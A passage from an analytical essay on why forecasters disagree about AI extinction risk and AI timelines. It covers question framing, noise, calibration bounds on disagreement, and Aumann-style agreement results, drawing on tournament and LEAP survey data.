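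The same people give very different estimates for extinction and for catastrophe. For all causes combined by 2100, the tournament's superforecasters gave 1% for extinction and 9% for catastrophe, while the experts gave 6% and 20%. Comparing the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe with the experts' figure for extinction would wrongly suggest that the superforecasters were more worried.

Time horizons can have an even larger effect. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The institute also asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, which included AI causing the population to fall by at least half along with a large drop in wellbeing. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%, so the ratio between their estimates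 fell from 250 to 1.3. Much of the dispute between the groups was about when things might go wrong, but a question that stops at 2100 makes it look like a dispute about whether they will.

The dates people give also depend on how a question defines the milestone. AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do every task, and separately when it would be able to do every occupation. The answers differed significantly, which surprised AI Impacts because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

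Some surveys also ask for the risk on the assumption that advanced AI arrives, while others ask for the risk overall. The two are related by

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction if no AGI)

In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, assuming human-level AI arrives. The tournament's AI experts gave their 3% without that assumption. Someone could consistently give both answers if they thought human-level AI had a 60% chance of arriving this century and the risk without it was negligible, since 60% of 5% is 3%.

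The formula can also be used in reverse to find an upper limit on the chance each group gave to AGI by 2070. In the institute's follow-up survey, the superforecasters put the risk at 0.225% overall and 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, which implies they gave its arrival by then a chance of at most 22.5%. The experts' figures of 2% and 6% imply at most 33%. If those limits are close to what people believed, the groups differed by a factor of about 1.5 on the chance of AGI by 2070 and by a factor of six on how dangerous it would be. These factors are approximate, because medians of different questions don't combine exactly.

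### A vote share reported as a probability

In November 2025 two readers objected to the first LEAP report's best-known result, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for the progress made by then.

A forecast of a vote share can differ a lot from a probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. Her expected vote share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is her best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalises the squared error. Under a rule that penalised the absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks most likely. People don't do this calculation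 in the middle of a long survey, and the scenario descriptions alone ran to more than three pages. One superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread the question. So the answers are probably a mixture of vote forecasts and probabilities of rapid progress, and no one can tell which are which.

The critics also thought the scenarios were skewed toward fast progress. Even in the "slow" one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The form had no option for anything slower. A member of the institute's team replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. That reply is reasonable, but it also shows how differently people interpreted the same scenarios.

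The institute changed its wording to say that the average expert predicts 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended the question, arguing that a future vote can be scored but a personal judgment of what counts as rapid cannot, and he denied that the error affected the report's main findings. He is right about the contrast with the company leaders, since someone who shared Altman's expectations would also expect most of the panel to choose "rapid". But calculations that treat 23% and 28% as the chances of rapid and slow progress are less reliable, including the rough range of 4% to 8% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 30%, and it is unclear how much of the spread comes from different expectations about AI and how much from different readings of the form.

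### Bias, information and noise

Even if everyone reads the question correctly and has a suitable format, their answers will still vary for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, like mood or the last article they read. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) propose a statistical model, usually shortened to BIN, for separating this variation from other sources of forecast error.

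In the model, bias is a systematic lean, such as giving probabilities that are too high on question after question. Information is the part of the variation in someone's forecasts that follows what later happens, so a forecaster who tends to give higher probabilities to events that do occur has information. Noise is the variation unrelated to the outcome. A forecaster who says 70% on Monday and 50% on Thursday, with no news in between, is noisy. Two forecasters with the same evidence also add noise to their group if they use "unlikely" to mean different numbers.

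Fitting the model takes many questions with known answers. The data came from four geopolitical tournaments that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran between 2011 and 2015. Satopää (2023), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, reports over 20,000 forecasters, 500 questions and a million forecasts. The researchers wanted to know why training in probabilistic reasoning, working in teams and grouping the best performers together made people more accurate.

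The organisers designed all three to reduce bias, but in a passage quoted on the website Commoncog, Satopää writes that only teamwork seems to have done so, while all three reduced noise. He attributes roughly half of the improvement in accuracy to noise reduction. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary of the paper, adds that the effect was small for training and large for teamwork. If noise mattered that much in forecasts of elections and treaties, where people had regular feedback, it is hard to believe that it matters less in forecasts of extinction.

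Noise cancels out when estimates are averaged. A companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), finds that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information. Averaging does not reduce an error that everybody shares. The public's estimates of 2% and 1 in 30 million were both medians of a large sample, so most of the individual noise was already gone, but they still differed by a factor of 600,000.

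Nobody can fit the BIN model to forecasts of extinction by 2100, because there is no outcome to compare them with. A low answer could come from bias, from noise or from knowing something that the others don't. So a wide spread of estimates isn't enough to show that any particular person's view is mistaken, but the number they write down may still be wrong. If ten people would all settle on 1% after careful thought, and one of them writes 0.04% today, that number is too low by a factor of 25, and anybody who acts on it will be overconfident.

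### Quoting the most extreme voices

A range from the lowest to the highest estimate grows with the number of people asked, even if their opinions don't change. Suppose everyone in a large population leans towards 1%, and their answers scatter around it in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. About two-thirds of them are then within a factor of three or so of 1%. The typical results for a small and a large sample are:

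| People asked | Lowest answer | Highest answer | Highest divided by lowest | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17% | 5.9% | 35 | about 0.5% to 2.2% |
| 300 | 0.04% | 28% | 750 | about 0.5% to 2.2% |

A journalist who interviewed the two most extreme people in the larger sample would report that experts disagree by a factor of 750. The scatter in this example could be pure noise, in which case those two people hold the same view. Averaging all 300 answers on the logarithmic scale would usually give between 0.9% and 1.1%.

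Quartiles barely depend on the number of people, and they still work when some answers are zero. Variance doesn't grow with the sample either, and it uses every answer, but it works poorly for tiny probabilities. On an ordinary scale a few high answers dominate it, and on a logarithmic scale it can't include answers of zero. Neither problem is serious for quantities such as the share of work hours that AI will assist, so splitting the variance into within-forecaster and between-forecaster parts works well for them.

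The public argument about AI comes largely from people with extreme views. The company leaders who give the earliest dates get far more attention than the 76 industry panelists in LEAP, who hardly differed from the other experts. People who publish a probability of extinction usually have a case to make, and those who find the idea silly often don't publish one. Yann LeCun, one of the most prominent sceptics among AI researchers, has declined to give an exact number, saying only that extinction from AI is less likely than extinction from an asteroid. The institute's 250-fold gap came from participants it had picked because their views were far apart.

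### What is left of the gap

Measurement probably explains only part of the eightfold gap between the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters. Both groups answered the same question in the same months and in percentages, so differences of definition or condition explain none of it. Chance could explain a little. If the 29 experts' answers scatter by about one order of magnitude, who happened to take part would typically shift their median by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. The answer format could explain much more, but only if it shifts the two groups' answers by different amounts, and the one experiment on format didn't include these groups. A fair guess is that measurement accounts for a factor of about two and that at least a fourfold difference in belief remains, though an experiment on format with experts and superforecasters could overturn that.

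Much of the eleven-order-of-magnitude range in the superforecasters' estimates may not reflect belief. Changing how the question was asked shifted the public's estimates by nearly six orders of magnitude, and a few people at the bottom of the scale determine how far the superforecasters' range extends. The tournament also found that people who gave high numbers for AI gave high numbers for pandemics and nuclear war. That might reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, or a habit of writing 1% where someone else would write 0.001%.

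The way questions are asked explains the least spread in forecasts of dates and quantities. These forecasts don't involve tiny probabilities, LEAP defines the dates and quantities in detail, and about half of the variance in the answers still comes from differences between experts.

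## How far apart well-calibrated forecasters can be

A fourfold gap probably remains between the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters. That gap would show overconfidence only if calibrated people could not disagree so much. The amount by which calibrated people can disagree has exact limits, but they are surprisingly loose for small probabilities.

The limits on how far calibrated forecasters can disagree apply to long runs of questions, as calibration does. If calibrated forecasters would give a certain set of conflicting answers on at most 5% of questions, then seeing such answers once is evidence, but not proof, that at least one of the people who gave them is miscalibrated.

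### Date ranges that cannot all be right

Suppose four people give 80% intervals for the year in which AI will reach some milestone:

- 2027 to 2031
- 2028 to 2036
- 2035 to 2060
- 2045 to 2100

No year lies inside more than two of these intervals, so at least two of the four people will miss whatever happens. In general, if N people give intervals and no value lies inside more than m of them, at least a fraction 1 − m/N of the people must miss. Here that fraction is 1 − 2/4, or half.

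Calibrated people miss with 20% of their 80% intervals, so over many questions an average of 20% of the group misses, whether or not the members tend to go wrong together. If at least half the group misses on a fraction q of the questions, those questions alone add at least q × 50% to the average miss rate. Since that average is 20%, q can be at most 20/50, or 40% (this is Markov's inequality). A calibrated group could therefore produce a set of intervals like the one above on at most 40% of questions.

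The four intervals are weak evidence of overconfidence, because half or more of a well-calibrated group can miss on up to 40% of questions. The group would reach that cap only if nobody missed on 60% of questions and exactly half the group missed on the rest. If the four people's misses were unrelated, two or more of them would miss on only 18% of questions. With forty people and unrelated misses, half or more would miss on about 2 questions in 100,000. If their misses may be related, the cap is still 40%, whatever the size of the group. So the same disagreement among forty people could be strong evidence of overconfidence or unremarkable, depending on how much their errors are shared.

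More conflict on a single question doesn't lower the cap much either. If ten people gave intervals that didn't overlap, nine of them would have to miss, and the cap would still be 20/90, or 22%. It can't fall below 20%, because calibrated forecasters can all miss on the same fifth of the questions.

This kind of evidence is strong when it repeats across unrelated questions. Carlini collected a set of 90% intervals on competitive programming, at least half of which must miss. The chance that well-calibrated forecasters would produce such a set is at most 10/50, or 20%. If three unrelated questions all turned out this way, the chance would be at most 0.8%. Carlini found the pattern on every question, but all his questions were about AI, so one shared misjudgement could have produced it on several of them.

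Honest intervals for the arrival of AGI tend to be too long for this test. The median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance that AGI would not arrive before 2100. This expert's 80% interval begins before 2039 and runs past 2100, because an 80% interval leaves only 10% above its upper end. Forecasters this unsure can have medians decades apart without any of them having to be wrong.

### Comparing doubt with disagreement

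Counting overlaps uses only the ends of the intervals. A stronger test compares within-forecaster variance with between-forecaster variance, and it rests on a piece of algebra. Write t for the true value, mᵢ for one person's central estimate (the mean of their distribution) and M for the average of everybody's central estimates. Each person's error splits into two parts:

mᵢ − t = (mᵢ − M) + (M − t)

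Squaring this gives (mᵢ − M)², plus (M − t)², plus a cross term, 2(mᵢ − M)(M − t). The cross term disappears when we average over people, because distances above and below an average cancel. What remains is

average squared error of individuals = squared error of their average + between-forecaster variance

The two panelists from the earlier example expected 10% and 30%, so their average was 20% and their between-forecaster variance was 100. If the true value is 20%, each is off by 10 points, and their average squared error is 100. If it is 50%, they are off by 40 and 20 points, and their average squared error is 1,000, which is the squared error of their average (30²) plus the variance (100). Their average squared error is at least 100 whatever the true value is, so their disagreement sets a minimum on their error before anyone knows the answer.

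A person's stated variance is the squared error they expect from their own central estimate. For calibrated people the expected and actual errors match over many questions. Replacing the left side of the equation with what they claimed gives, on average over questions,

within-forecaster variance = squared error of the group's average + between-forecaster variance

If forecasters are calibrated, their within-forecaster variance must on average be at least as large as the between-forecaster variance, because a squared error can't be negative. The within-forecaster variance must therefore be at least 50% of the sum of the two.

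Passing narrowly is also suspicious. If the within share is only just above half, calibration requires the group's average to be almost exactly right, because calibrated forecasters' two variances differ only by the squared error of that average.

A group that fails contains overprecise people, but perhaps only a few. For example, ten people might each state a standard deviation of 10 points, with nine expecting 20% and one expecting 100%. The within-forecaster variance is then 100 and the between-forecaster variance is 576, so the group fails badly. Without the tenth person, the between-forecaster variance would be zero.

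### What the test gives for LEAP

The shares below come from Murphy and colleagues.

| Question | Group | Within forecasters | Between forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | Experts | 65% | 35% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | Experts | 53% | 47% |
| Driverless share of ride-hailing trips, 2030 | Experts | 53% | 47% |
| Driverless share of ride-hailing trips, 2030 | Superforecasters | 52% | 48% |
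| Driverless share of ride-hailing trips, 2030 | Public | 34% | 66% |
| AI-discovered share of new drug sales, 2030 | Experts | 41% | 59% |
| AI-discovered share of new drug sales, 2040 | Experts | 48% | 52% |
| All questions of this kind | Experts | 49% | 51% |
| All questions of this kind | Public | 37% | 63% |

At face value, the public clearly fails and the experts narrowly fail. The experts pass on driverless taxis and work hours but fail on drug discovery.

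The experts' pass on work hours in 2030 is weaker than it looks. The pooled forecast has a standard deviation of 22 points, which is a variance of 484. The experts' own uncertainty accounts for 53% of this, or about 257, and their disagreement for 47%, or about 227. The difference, 6% of the total, is about 29, the square of 5.4. So if the experts were calibrated on questions like this one, the panel's average would typically land within 5 or 6 points of the truth, while the average panelist expected to miss by about 16. That is a lot of accuracy to expect from an average, for a quantity that stood at about 4% in late 2024.

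The panelists' distributions would have to be wider to be well calibrated, but how much wider depends on the accuracy of the group's average, which nobody knows yet. The table shows how much the typical standard deviation would have to increase to restore calibration if no panelist changed their central estimate.

| Squared error of the group's average | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2% wider | 30% wider |
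| Half the between-forecaster variance | 25% wider | 60% wider |
| Equal to the between-forecaster variance | 44% wider | 85% wider |

The top row is the minimum that the disagreement implies, assuming the group's average is perfect. The other rows are illustrations, but the average certainly has some error.

Murphy and colleagues publish the shares but do not conclude from them that anyone is overprecise. They plan to check calibration when the questions resolve. The inference from variances goes beyond their paper, and there are several reasons to treat it as tentative.

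The first problem is how the shares are averaged. The test applies to variances added up in common units, but the experts' 49% and the public's 37% are average shares across questions about dollars, percentages and other quantities. Suppose one question has a within variance of 1 and a between variance of 3, and another has 12 and 8. The within shares are 25% and 60%, which average 42.5% and appear to fail the test. But the variances add up to 13 within and 11 between, which passes. The experts' shortfall of one percentage point is much too small to rule out this explanation, though the public's shortfall of 13 points might be large enough.

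The tails, which come from fitted curves, also matter. For a quantity with no floor or ceiling, a range of 19 points between the quartiles implies a standard deviation of about 14 points if the distribution is normal. If the tails are moderately heavier (a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom), the same quartiles imply a standard deviation of about 17 points, which makes the variance 44% larger. An increase of that size would be enough for the experts to pass the test comfortably, but not for the public to pass it.

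Using the raw quartiles avoids relying on the fitted curves, but the results are less favourable to the panelists. If the distributions all have roughly the same shape, the squares of the ranges can replace the variances. For driverless taxis in 2030, the ranges given earlier put the within share at about 45% for experts and 28% for the public. The typical superforecaster's own range was 16 points, and the middle half of the superforecasters' central estimates covered 22, so their share was about 35%. All three are lower than the published shares. One likely reason is that the published figure averages everybody's variance, and a minority with very wide distributions can raise that average a lot. The superforecasters' narrow pass may therefore be due more to their least certain members than to the typical one.

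Misread questions also add to the variance between forecasters. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question on AI teaching in schools after finding that panelists had interpreted it in opposite ways. Smaller misunderstandings presumably affected the remaining questions, making the panelists look more overprecise than they are.

Finally, the test holds only on average over many questions, and LEAP's questions all depend on how fast AI progresses. Calibrated people who happen to have seen conflicting evidence about AI progress would disagree more than the test allows on taxis, drugs and work hours at once. LEAP's many questions may amount to only a few independent ones. So the public's result is a good reason to suspect overprecision, and the experts' result is a much weaker one.

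### Two people and one event

Burdzy and Pal (2019) prove in *Contradictory Predictions* that if two experts share a prior but have different information about an event, the chance that their probabilities differ by at least 1 − d is at most 2d/(1 + d), for any d below one half. With d = 0.1, the experts are at least 90 percentage points apart no more than about 18% of the time. This limit can't be lowered, because some arrangement of information reaches it.

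The full proof is long, but the mathematician Jim Pitman found a short one for the slightly weaker cap of 2d, which is 20% here. We'll call the experts Ana and Ben and keep d = 0.1.

1. If they are 90 points apart, one of them says 10% or less and the other says 90% or more.
2. Take the cases where Ana is low and Ben is high. Sometimes the event happens, which counts against Ana. She is calibrated, so events she puts at 10% or less happen at most a tenth of the time. These cases therefore make up at most a tenth of the occasions on which Ana is low.
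3. Sometimes the event doesn't happen, which counts against Ben. By the same reasoning, these cases make up at most a tenth of the occasions on which Ben is high.
4. The cases where Ana is high and Ben is low obey the same limits with the names swapped.
5. Adding everything up, the two are 90 points apart on at most a tenth of (the occasions when Ana is low or high) plus a tenth of (the occasions when Ben is low or high). Ana can't be both low and high at once, so her occasions add up to at most 100%, and so do Ben's. The total is at most 10% + 10%, or 20%.

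Calibration permits only a limited number of errors, and each contradiction between Ana and Ben uses up some of them. The resulting limit on disagreement applies to any two people whose forecasts match the frequencies over the same long list of questions, however they reached their numbers. The assumption of a common prior is therefore hardly needed for such a list. For a single event that will never be repeated, the limit holds only if the two people share a prior.

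A lottery with eleven tickets reaches the cap of 18% exactly. One ticket is drawn, and it wins if it is number 1 or 2. Ana learns only whether it was number 1, Ben learns only whether it was number 2, and each estimates the chance that the drawn ticket wins. If number 1 was drawn, Ana says 100%. Ben knows that ten tickets remain possible and that one of them wins, so he says 10%. If number 2 was drawn, their positions are reversed. If any other ticket was drawn, both say 10%. They are therefore 90 points apart whenever number 1 or 2 is drawn, which happens 2 times in 11.

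Burdzy and Pitman (2019) show in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions* that the cap falls to d when one expert knows everything the other does and more. This would apply to a lab insider who had read everything an outside expert had read and had also seen unreleased models.

| Gap of at least | Different information | One knows everything the other knows |
|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 57% | 40% |
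| 80 points | 33% | 20% |
| 90 points | 18% | 10% |
| 95 points | 9.5% | 5% |
| 99 points | 2% | 1% |

The table has no row for 50 points because two calibrated people can differ by 50 points on every forecast. For example, if one has seen how a fair coin landed and the other hasn't, the first gives heads a probability of 0% or 100% and the second gives it 50%.

Burdzy and Pitman also give a limit of 2p(1 − p) on the average gap, where p is the probability the two people would give with no special information. The average gap can't exceed 5.8 percentage points if p is 3%, or 18 points if p is 10%. The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters differed by 2.6 points, which is well below both limits.

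Disagreement is harder to reconcile with calibration when one forecaster always gives higher probabilities than the other. Over a long list of questions, a calibrated forecaster's average probability equals the share of events that happened. Two calibrated forecasters who answered the same questions therefore have the same average, even if they disagree on every question. The rain forecasters both average 30%. If one person puts every risk on a list below 1% and another puts them all above 10%, at least one of them is miscalibrated, because the share of those risks that happen can't be both below 1% and above 10%.

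### More people, wider gaps

The limit is looser for two people chosen from a large group because they disagree than for two people picked in advance. *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents* (Cichomski and Osękowski, 2022) extends the theorem to n experts. For g above one half, the chance that some pair among them is at least g apart is at most n(1 − g)/(2 − g), or 100% if the formula gives more than that. For a gap of 90 points, the limit is n/11, which is 18% for two experts and 45% for five. With eleven or more experts, there is no limit.

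Eleven perfectly calibrated experts could include two who are 90 percentage points apart on every question. Suppose each question is equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Each time, one expert learns the answer and gives it 100%, nine see evidence that leads them to give it 90%, and one sees misleading evidence and gives it 10%. The roles are assigned at random for each question, and the ten uncertain experts can't tell whether their own evidence is misleading. All eleven are calibrated, because whenever an expert is 90% sure of an answer, it is right nine times out of ten, and whenever an expert is certain, the answer is always right.

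Cichomski and Osękowski also report that the widest gap among well-calibrated forecasters can average at most 50 points for two people, 75 for five and 90 for eleven. Their formula gives 96 points for a group of 29, the number of AI experts in the tournament. Those experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from almost nothing to near certainty, but having two people that far apart in a group that large is not by itself a sign of miscalibration. Having many people at both ends would be, and the variance test is better for detecting that.

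### Why small probabilities can differ so much

For a yes/no event, the true value is 1 or 0 and the forecaster's central estimate is the probability p. The variance implied by that estimate is p(1 − p), which is also the Brier score a calibrated forecaster expects. The variance test therefore applies directly, so on average over questions, a calibrated group's mean p(1 − p) must be at least as large as the variance between its forecasters' probabilities.

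Suppose half of a group says 0.12% and the other half says 20%. The values of p(1 − p) are 0.0012 and 0.16, which average 0.081. Each half is 9.94 points from the group's mean, so the between-forecaster variance is 0.0994², or 0.010. The group passes because this variance is well below the average of p(1 − p), even though one half's estimate is 167 times the other's. If half say 0.1% and half say 99%, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.0054 and the between-forecaster variance is 0.245. This group fails because the variance is about 45 times the average.

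When half of a group gives forecasts very close to zero, the group fails the test only if the other half goes above about two-thirds. Almost every dispute about extinction from AI is well within that limit. For two equal-sized groups at the tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3%, the variance of the forecasts would be 0.0002, and the average of p(1 − p), which the variance must not exceed, would be 0.016. For the concerned and sceptical camps in the institute's later project, at 25% and 0.1%, the variance would be 0.016 and the average 0.094.

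The full spread among the tournament's AI experts also passes this test, but by a smaller margin. If their estimates for 2100 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a thousand to certainty, the between-forecaster variance would be about 0.051, below the average p(1 − p) of about 0.072. Adding the two answers that fell far below this range hardly changes the result.

Forecasts of AGI dates come closer to the limit on how far calibrated forecasters can differ, because people use the whole scale from 0% to 100%. According to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the median expert surveyed gave a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, while a quarter gave less than 1% and another quarter more than 60%. If the outer quarters sat exactly at 1% and 60%, and everybody else at 20%, the group would pass the test,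 with an average p(1 − p) of 0.14 against a variance of 0.05. If the outer quarters sat at 0% and 100%, it would fail, with 0.08 against 0.15. Both cases fit the published quartiles, so we can't tell from them whether the group passes. The experts also weren't asked about 2048 directly. The figures come from curves fitted to each expert's answers, so the most extreme values may be partly a product of the fitting.

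The test is so lenient with small probabilities because it measures disagreement in percentage points. Differences in information alone can make one forecaster's probability many times another's, even when the two are not many points apart. Suppose a clinic has 100,000 patients, 10,000 of whom have a disease. A nurse who has seen no test results gives each patient a 10% chance of having it. A doctor has results from a test that came back negative for 80,000 patients, 8 of whom are ill, and positive for 20,000, 9,992 of whom are ill. The doctor gives the first group a 0.01% chance and the second about 50%. Both the nurse and the doctor are perfectly calibrated, but for four out of five patients the nurse's probability is a thousand times the doctor's.

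Evidence that rules out a danger can lower most people's risk a thousandfold, as it does in the clinic, but evidence can only rarely raise a risk that much. If the uninformed probability is 0.01%, calibrated people can reach 10% or more at most one time in a thousand, since otherwise the event would happen more than 0.01% of the time. Similarly, if an uninformed observer would give the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction, better-informed people could reach the AI experts' 3% at most 13% of the time. If the less-informed person instead gave a calibrated 3%, better-informed people could reach 0.38% more often.

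Differences in information would most easily explain the gap between the groups if the superforecasters knew something reassuring that the experts don't. It is hard to think what that would be, because the two groups argued with each other for months. The people with the lowest estimates need such information most. A doctor who puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 0.01% can point to a test result, but someone who puts the risk from AI that low needs evidence that would rule out danger in nearly every case where a less informed person would still worry.

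A disagreement that passes the variance test can still be harmful. Suppose the event with estimates of 0.12% and 20% happens. The Brier scores are fairly close, at 1.00 and 0.64, but the log scores (the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened) are 6.7 and 1.6. If the event doesn't happen, the log scores are 0.001 and 0.22. On the log score, the low forecaster therefore needs about 23 similar events that don't happen to make up for one that does, compared with about 9 on the Brier score. If such events happen more than about 4% of the time, the forecaster at 20% has the better log score in the long run, and if they happen less often, the forecaster at 0.12% does. One side is probably making a serious mistake that the variance test can't detect.

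### Which disagreements are evidence of overconfidence

The table gives the largest share of questions on which calibrated people with a common prior could produce various disagreements.

| Disagreement | Largest possible share of questions |
|---|---|
| One person says 0% and another says 100% | 0% |
| Two people, picked in advance, say 0.1% and 99% | 2% |
| At least half of a group's 90% intervals must miss | 20% |
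| At least half of a group's 80% intervals must miss | 40% |
| One person says 0.1% and another says 25% | 75% |
| One person says 0.38% and another says 3% | 97% |
| Some pair among eleven or more people is 90 points apart | 100% |

Only the disagreement in the top row proves from a single question that two people are not both calibrated. A disagreement between 0.1% and 99% almost does. The 2% is a limit on how often two calibrated people would disagree this much, not the chance that both are calibrated. If both people were calibrated in half of all pairs, and the other pairs disagreed this much on 10% of questions, then a pair that disagreed this much would still have up to about a one in six chance of both being calibrated. The disagreement also wouldn't show whether one or both of them were overconfident, or which one.

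Intervals that don't overlap suggest overprecision, as do panels whose members differ from one another by more than their own stated uncertainty. This evidence becomes convincing when the same patterns recur on unrelated questions. The LEAP public's 37% and the intervals of Carlini's readers are evidence of this kind. The experts' 49% is close enough to the threshold that the way the shares were calculated could explain it.

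The best-known disagreement about AI, between the tournament's two medians for extinction by 2100, does not by itself prove anything about overconfidence. Neither does the 250-fold gap between the concerned and sceptical camps. It is more telling that the superforecasters' medians were below the AI experts' on all six of the tournament's questions about AI extinction and catastrophe. If those questions were unrelated, and there were many more like them, the two groups could not both be calibrated. But a single disagreement about how dangerous AI is would produce the same pattern.

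## Why the disagreement survives debate

Calibrated people can give very different probabilities if they know different things. In the lottery with eleven tickets, Ana and Ben were 90 points apart because each had learned something the other hadn't. The gap would close if they told each other their probabilities. If the ticket is number 1, Ana says 100%. Ben realises that she must have seen number 1, so he moves from 10% to 100%. If the ticket is neither 1 nor 2, both say 10% at first. Ben then knows that Ana didn't see number 1, Ana knows that Ben didn't see number 2, and both drop to zero.

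Debate should remove any disagreement about AI that comes from differences in information. The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters argued for months and barely changed their views, so much of their disagreement probably comes from something else.

### What should happen when people trade estimates

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people who share a prior can't hold different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

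Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana says 70% and Ben says 40%. Ana's evidence may differ across the situations in which this is common knowledge, but she says 70% in all of them, so the event must happen in 70% of them. The same reasoning about Ben gives 40%. Both figures describe the same set of situations, so they can't both be right.

Aumann's theorem applies once two people have announced their probabilities and neither would revise further. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that people can reach this point by talking. If each person's information can take only finitely many forms, two people who take turns announcing their probabilities, and revise after hearing each other, will end up with the same number.

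For example, a host draws one of twelve tickets, numbered 1 to 12, at random, and Ana and Ben estimate the chance that it is number 4 or 5. The host tells Ana whether the number is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9–12, and tells Ben whether it is in 1–5, 6–10 or 11–12. Each knows what kind of hint the other has. The ticket is number 1.

1. Ana knows the number is in 1–4, so she says 25%. She would have said 0% if it were in 9–12, so Ben learns that it is 8 or lower.
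2. Ben knows the number is in 1–5, so he says 40%. With the hint 6–10 he would have said 0%, so Ana learns that it is 5 or lower.
3. Ana says 25% again. With the hint 5–8 she would now know that the number was 5 and would say 100%, so Ben learns that it is in 1–4.
4. Ben says 25%, and they agree.

Ana never changed her estimate, but Ben changed his because she repeated hers after hearing his. Neither of them had to reveal the hint.

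Two people who reach agreement this way can end up with a worse estimate than if they had shared their evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben each see how a different fair coin landed, and both estimate the chance that the coins match. Each says 50%, so they agree at once, although they could be certain if they shared what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare. If the coins landed heads 51% of the time, Ana would say 51% after seeing heads and 49% after seeing tails, so Ben could infer what she saw.

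Long deadlocks are also possible in theory. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed cases in which two rational people repeat the same conflicting numbers for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that almost any finite exchange of estimates could be the start of a rational conversation. The exception is an exchange in which someone claims 0% or 100% and the other person doesn't agree immediately. A superforecaster who truly believed the chance of extinction was exactly zero could not have had a rational argument with an expert who stayed at 3%. For everyone else, a record of their estimates can't prove that anybody was irrational. But these deadlocks require a very particular arrangement of information. In almost every other arrangement, two people with a common prior reach in a single step the estimate they would have reached by pooling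 their evidence.

### Whether lasting disagreement is honest

These results assume that people share a prior, say what they believe, and update rationally on what they hear. The common prior matters most. The economists Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, argue that most of the other assumptions can be relaxed. People don't need to reason perfectly or be sure that they heard each other correctly. If each thinks there is only a small chance that the other is lying or confused, their estimates can differ only by a correspondingly small amount.

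Cowen and Hanson also describe a test that is easier to apply than Aumann's theorem. Ben shouldn't be able to predict whether Ana's next estimate will be above or below his latest one. If he expects hers to be higher, he has reason to think his own is too low and should already have raised it. The tournament's participants seem to have failed this test. The institute paid them to predict each other's answers, and by the later stages a superforecaster could safely predict that the AI experts would stay above her own number. If she shared a prior with them and thought them rational and honest, she should have raised her estimate.

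Cowen and Hanson think that people mostly disagree because each starts out believing that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field. Anyone with this belief can dismiss other people's estimates indefinitely, on any subject. Yet people criticise the same habit in others, for instance in a school administrator who thinks his own son deserves the prize. Cowen and Hanson call disagreement dishonest when it comes from breaking a standard that people apply to everyone else. They think people deceive themselves rather than lie, partly because self-confidence is useful for things other than finding the truth, such as selling a product or persevering with a difficult research project.

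They present this conclusion as tentative, and their evidence is weaker than the mathematics. The surveys show that people overrate their own ability, but not how much of any real dispute results from this. Two people could think equally well of each other's reasoning and still disagree indefinitely because they began with different views about how fast the world changes. Lasting disagreement shows that at least one of the assumptions is false, but finding out which one requires a closer look at the people who disagree.

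### Eight weeks of structured argument

The two sides may have failed to agree in the tournament simply because they hadn't argued properly. AI was only one of many subjects discussed over the tournament's four stages. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. Damien Laird wrote in a post-mortem that team discussion seemed to fall off as the tournament went on.

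The Forecasting Research Institute's later project, which ran in April and May 2023, was partly a test of these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with a knowledge of AI. Most of them were recruited through recommendations from the effective altruism movement and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

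The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone argued on a moderated forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

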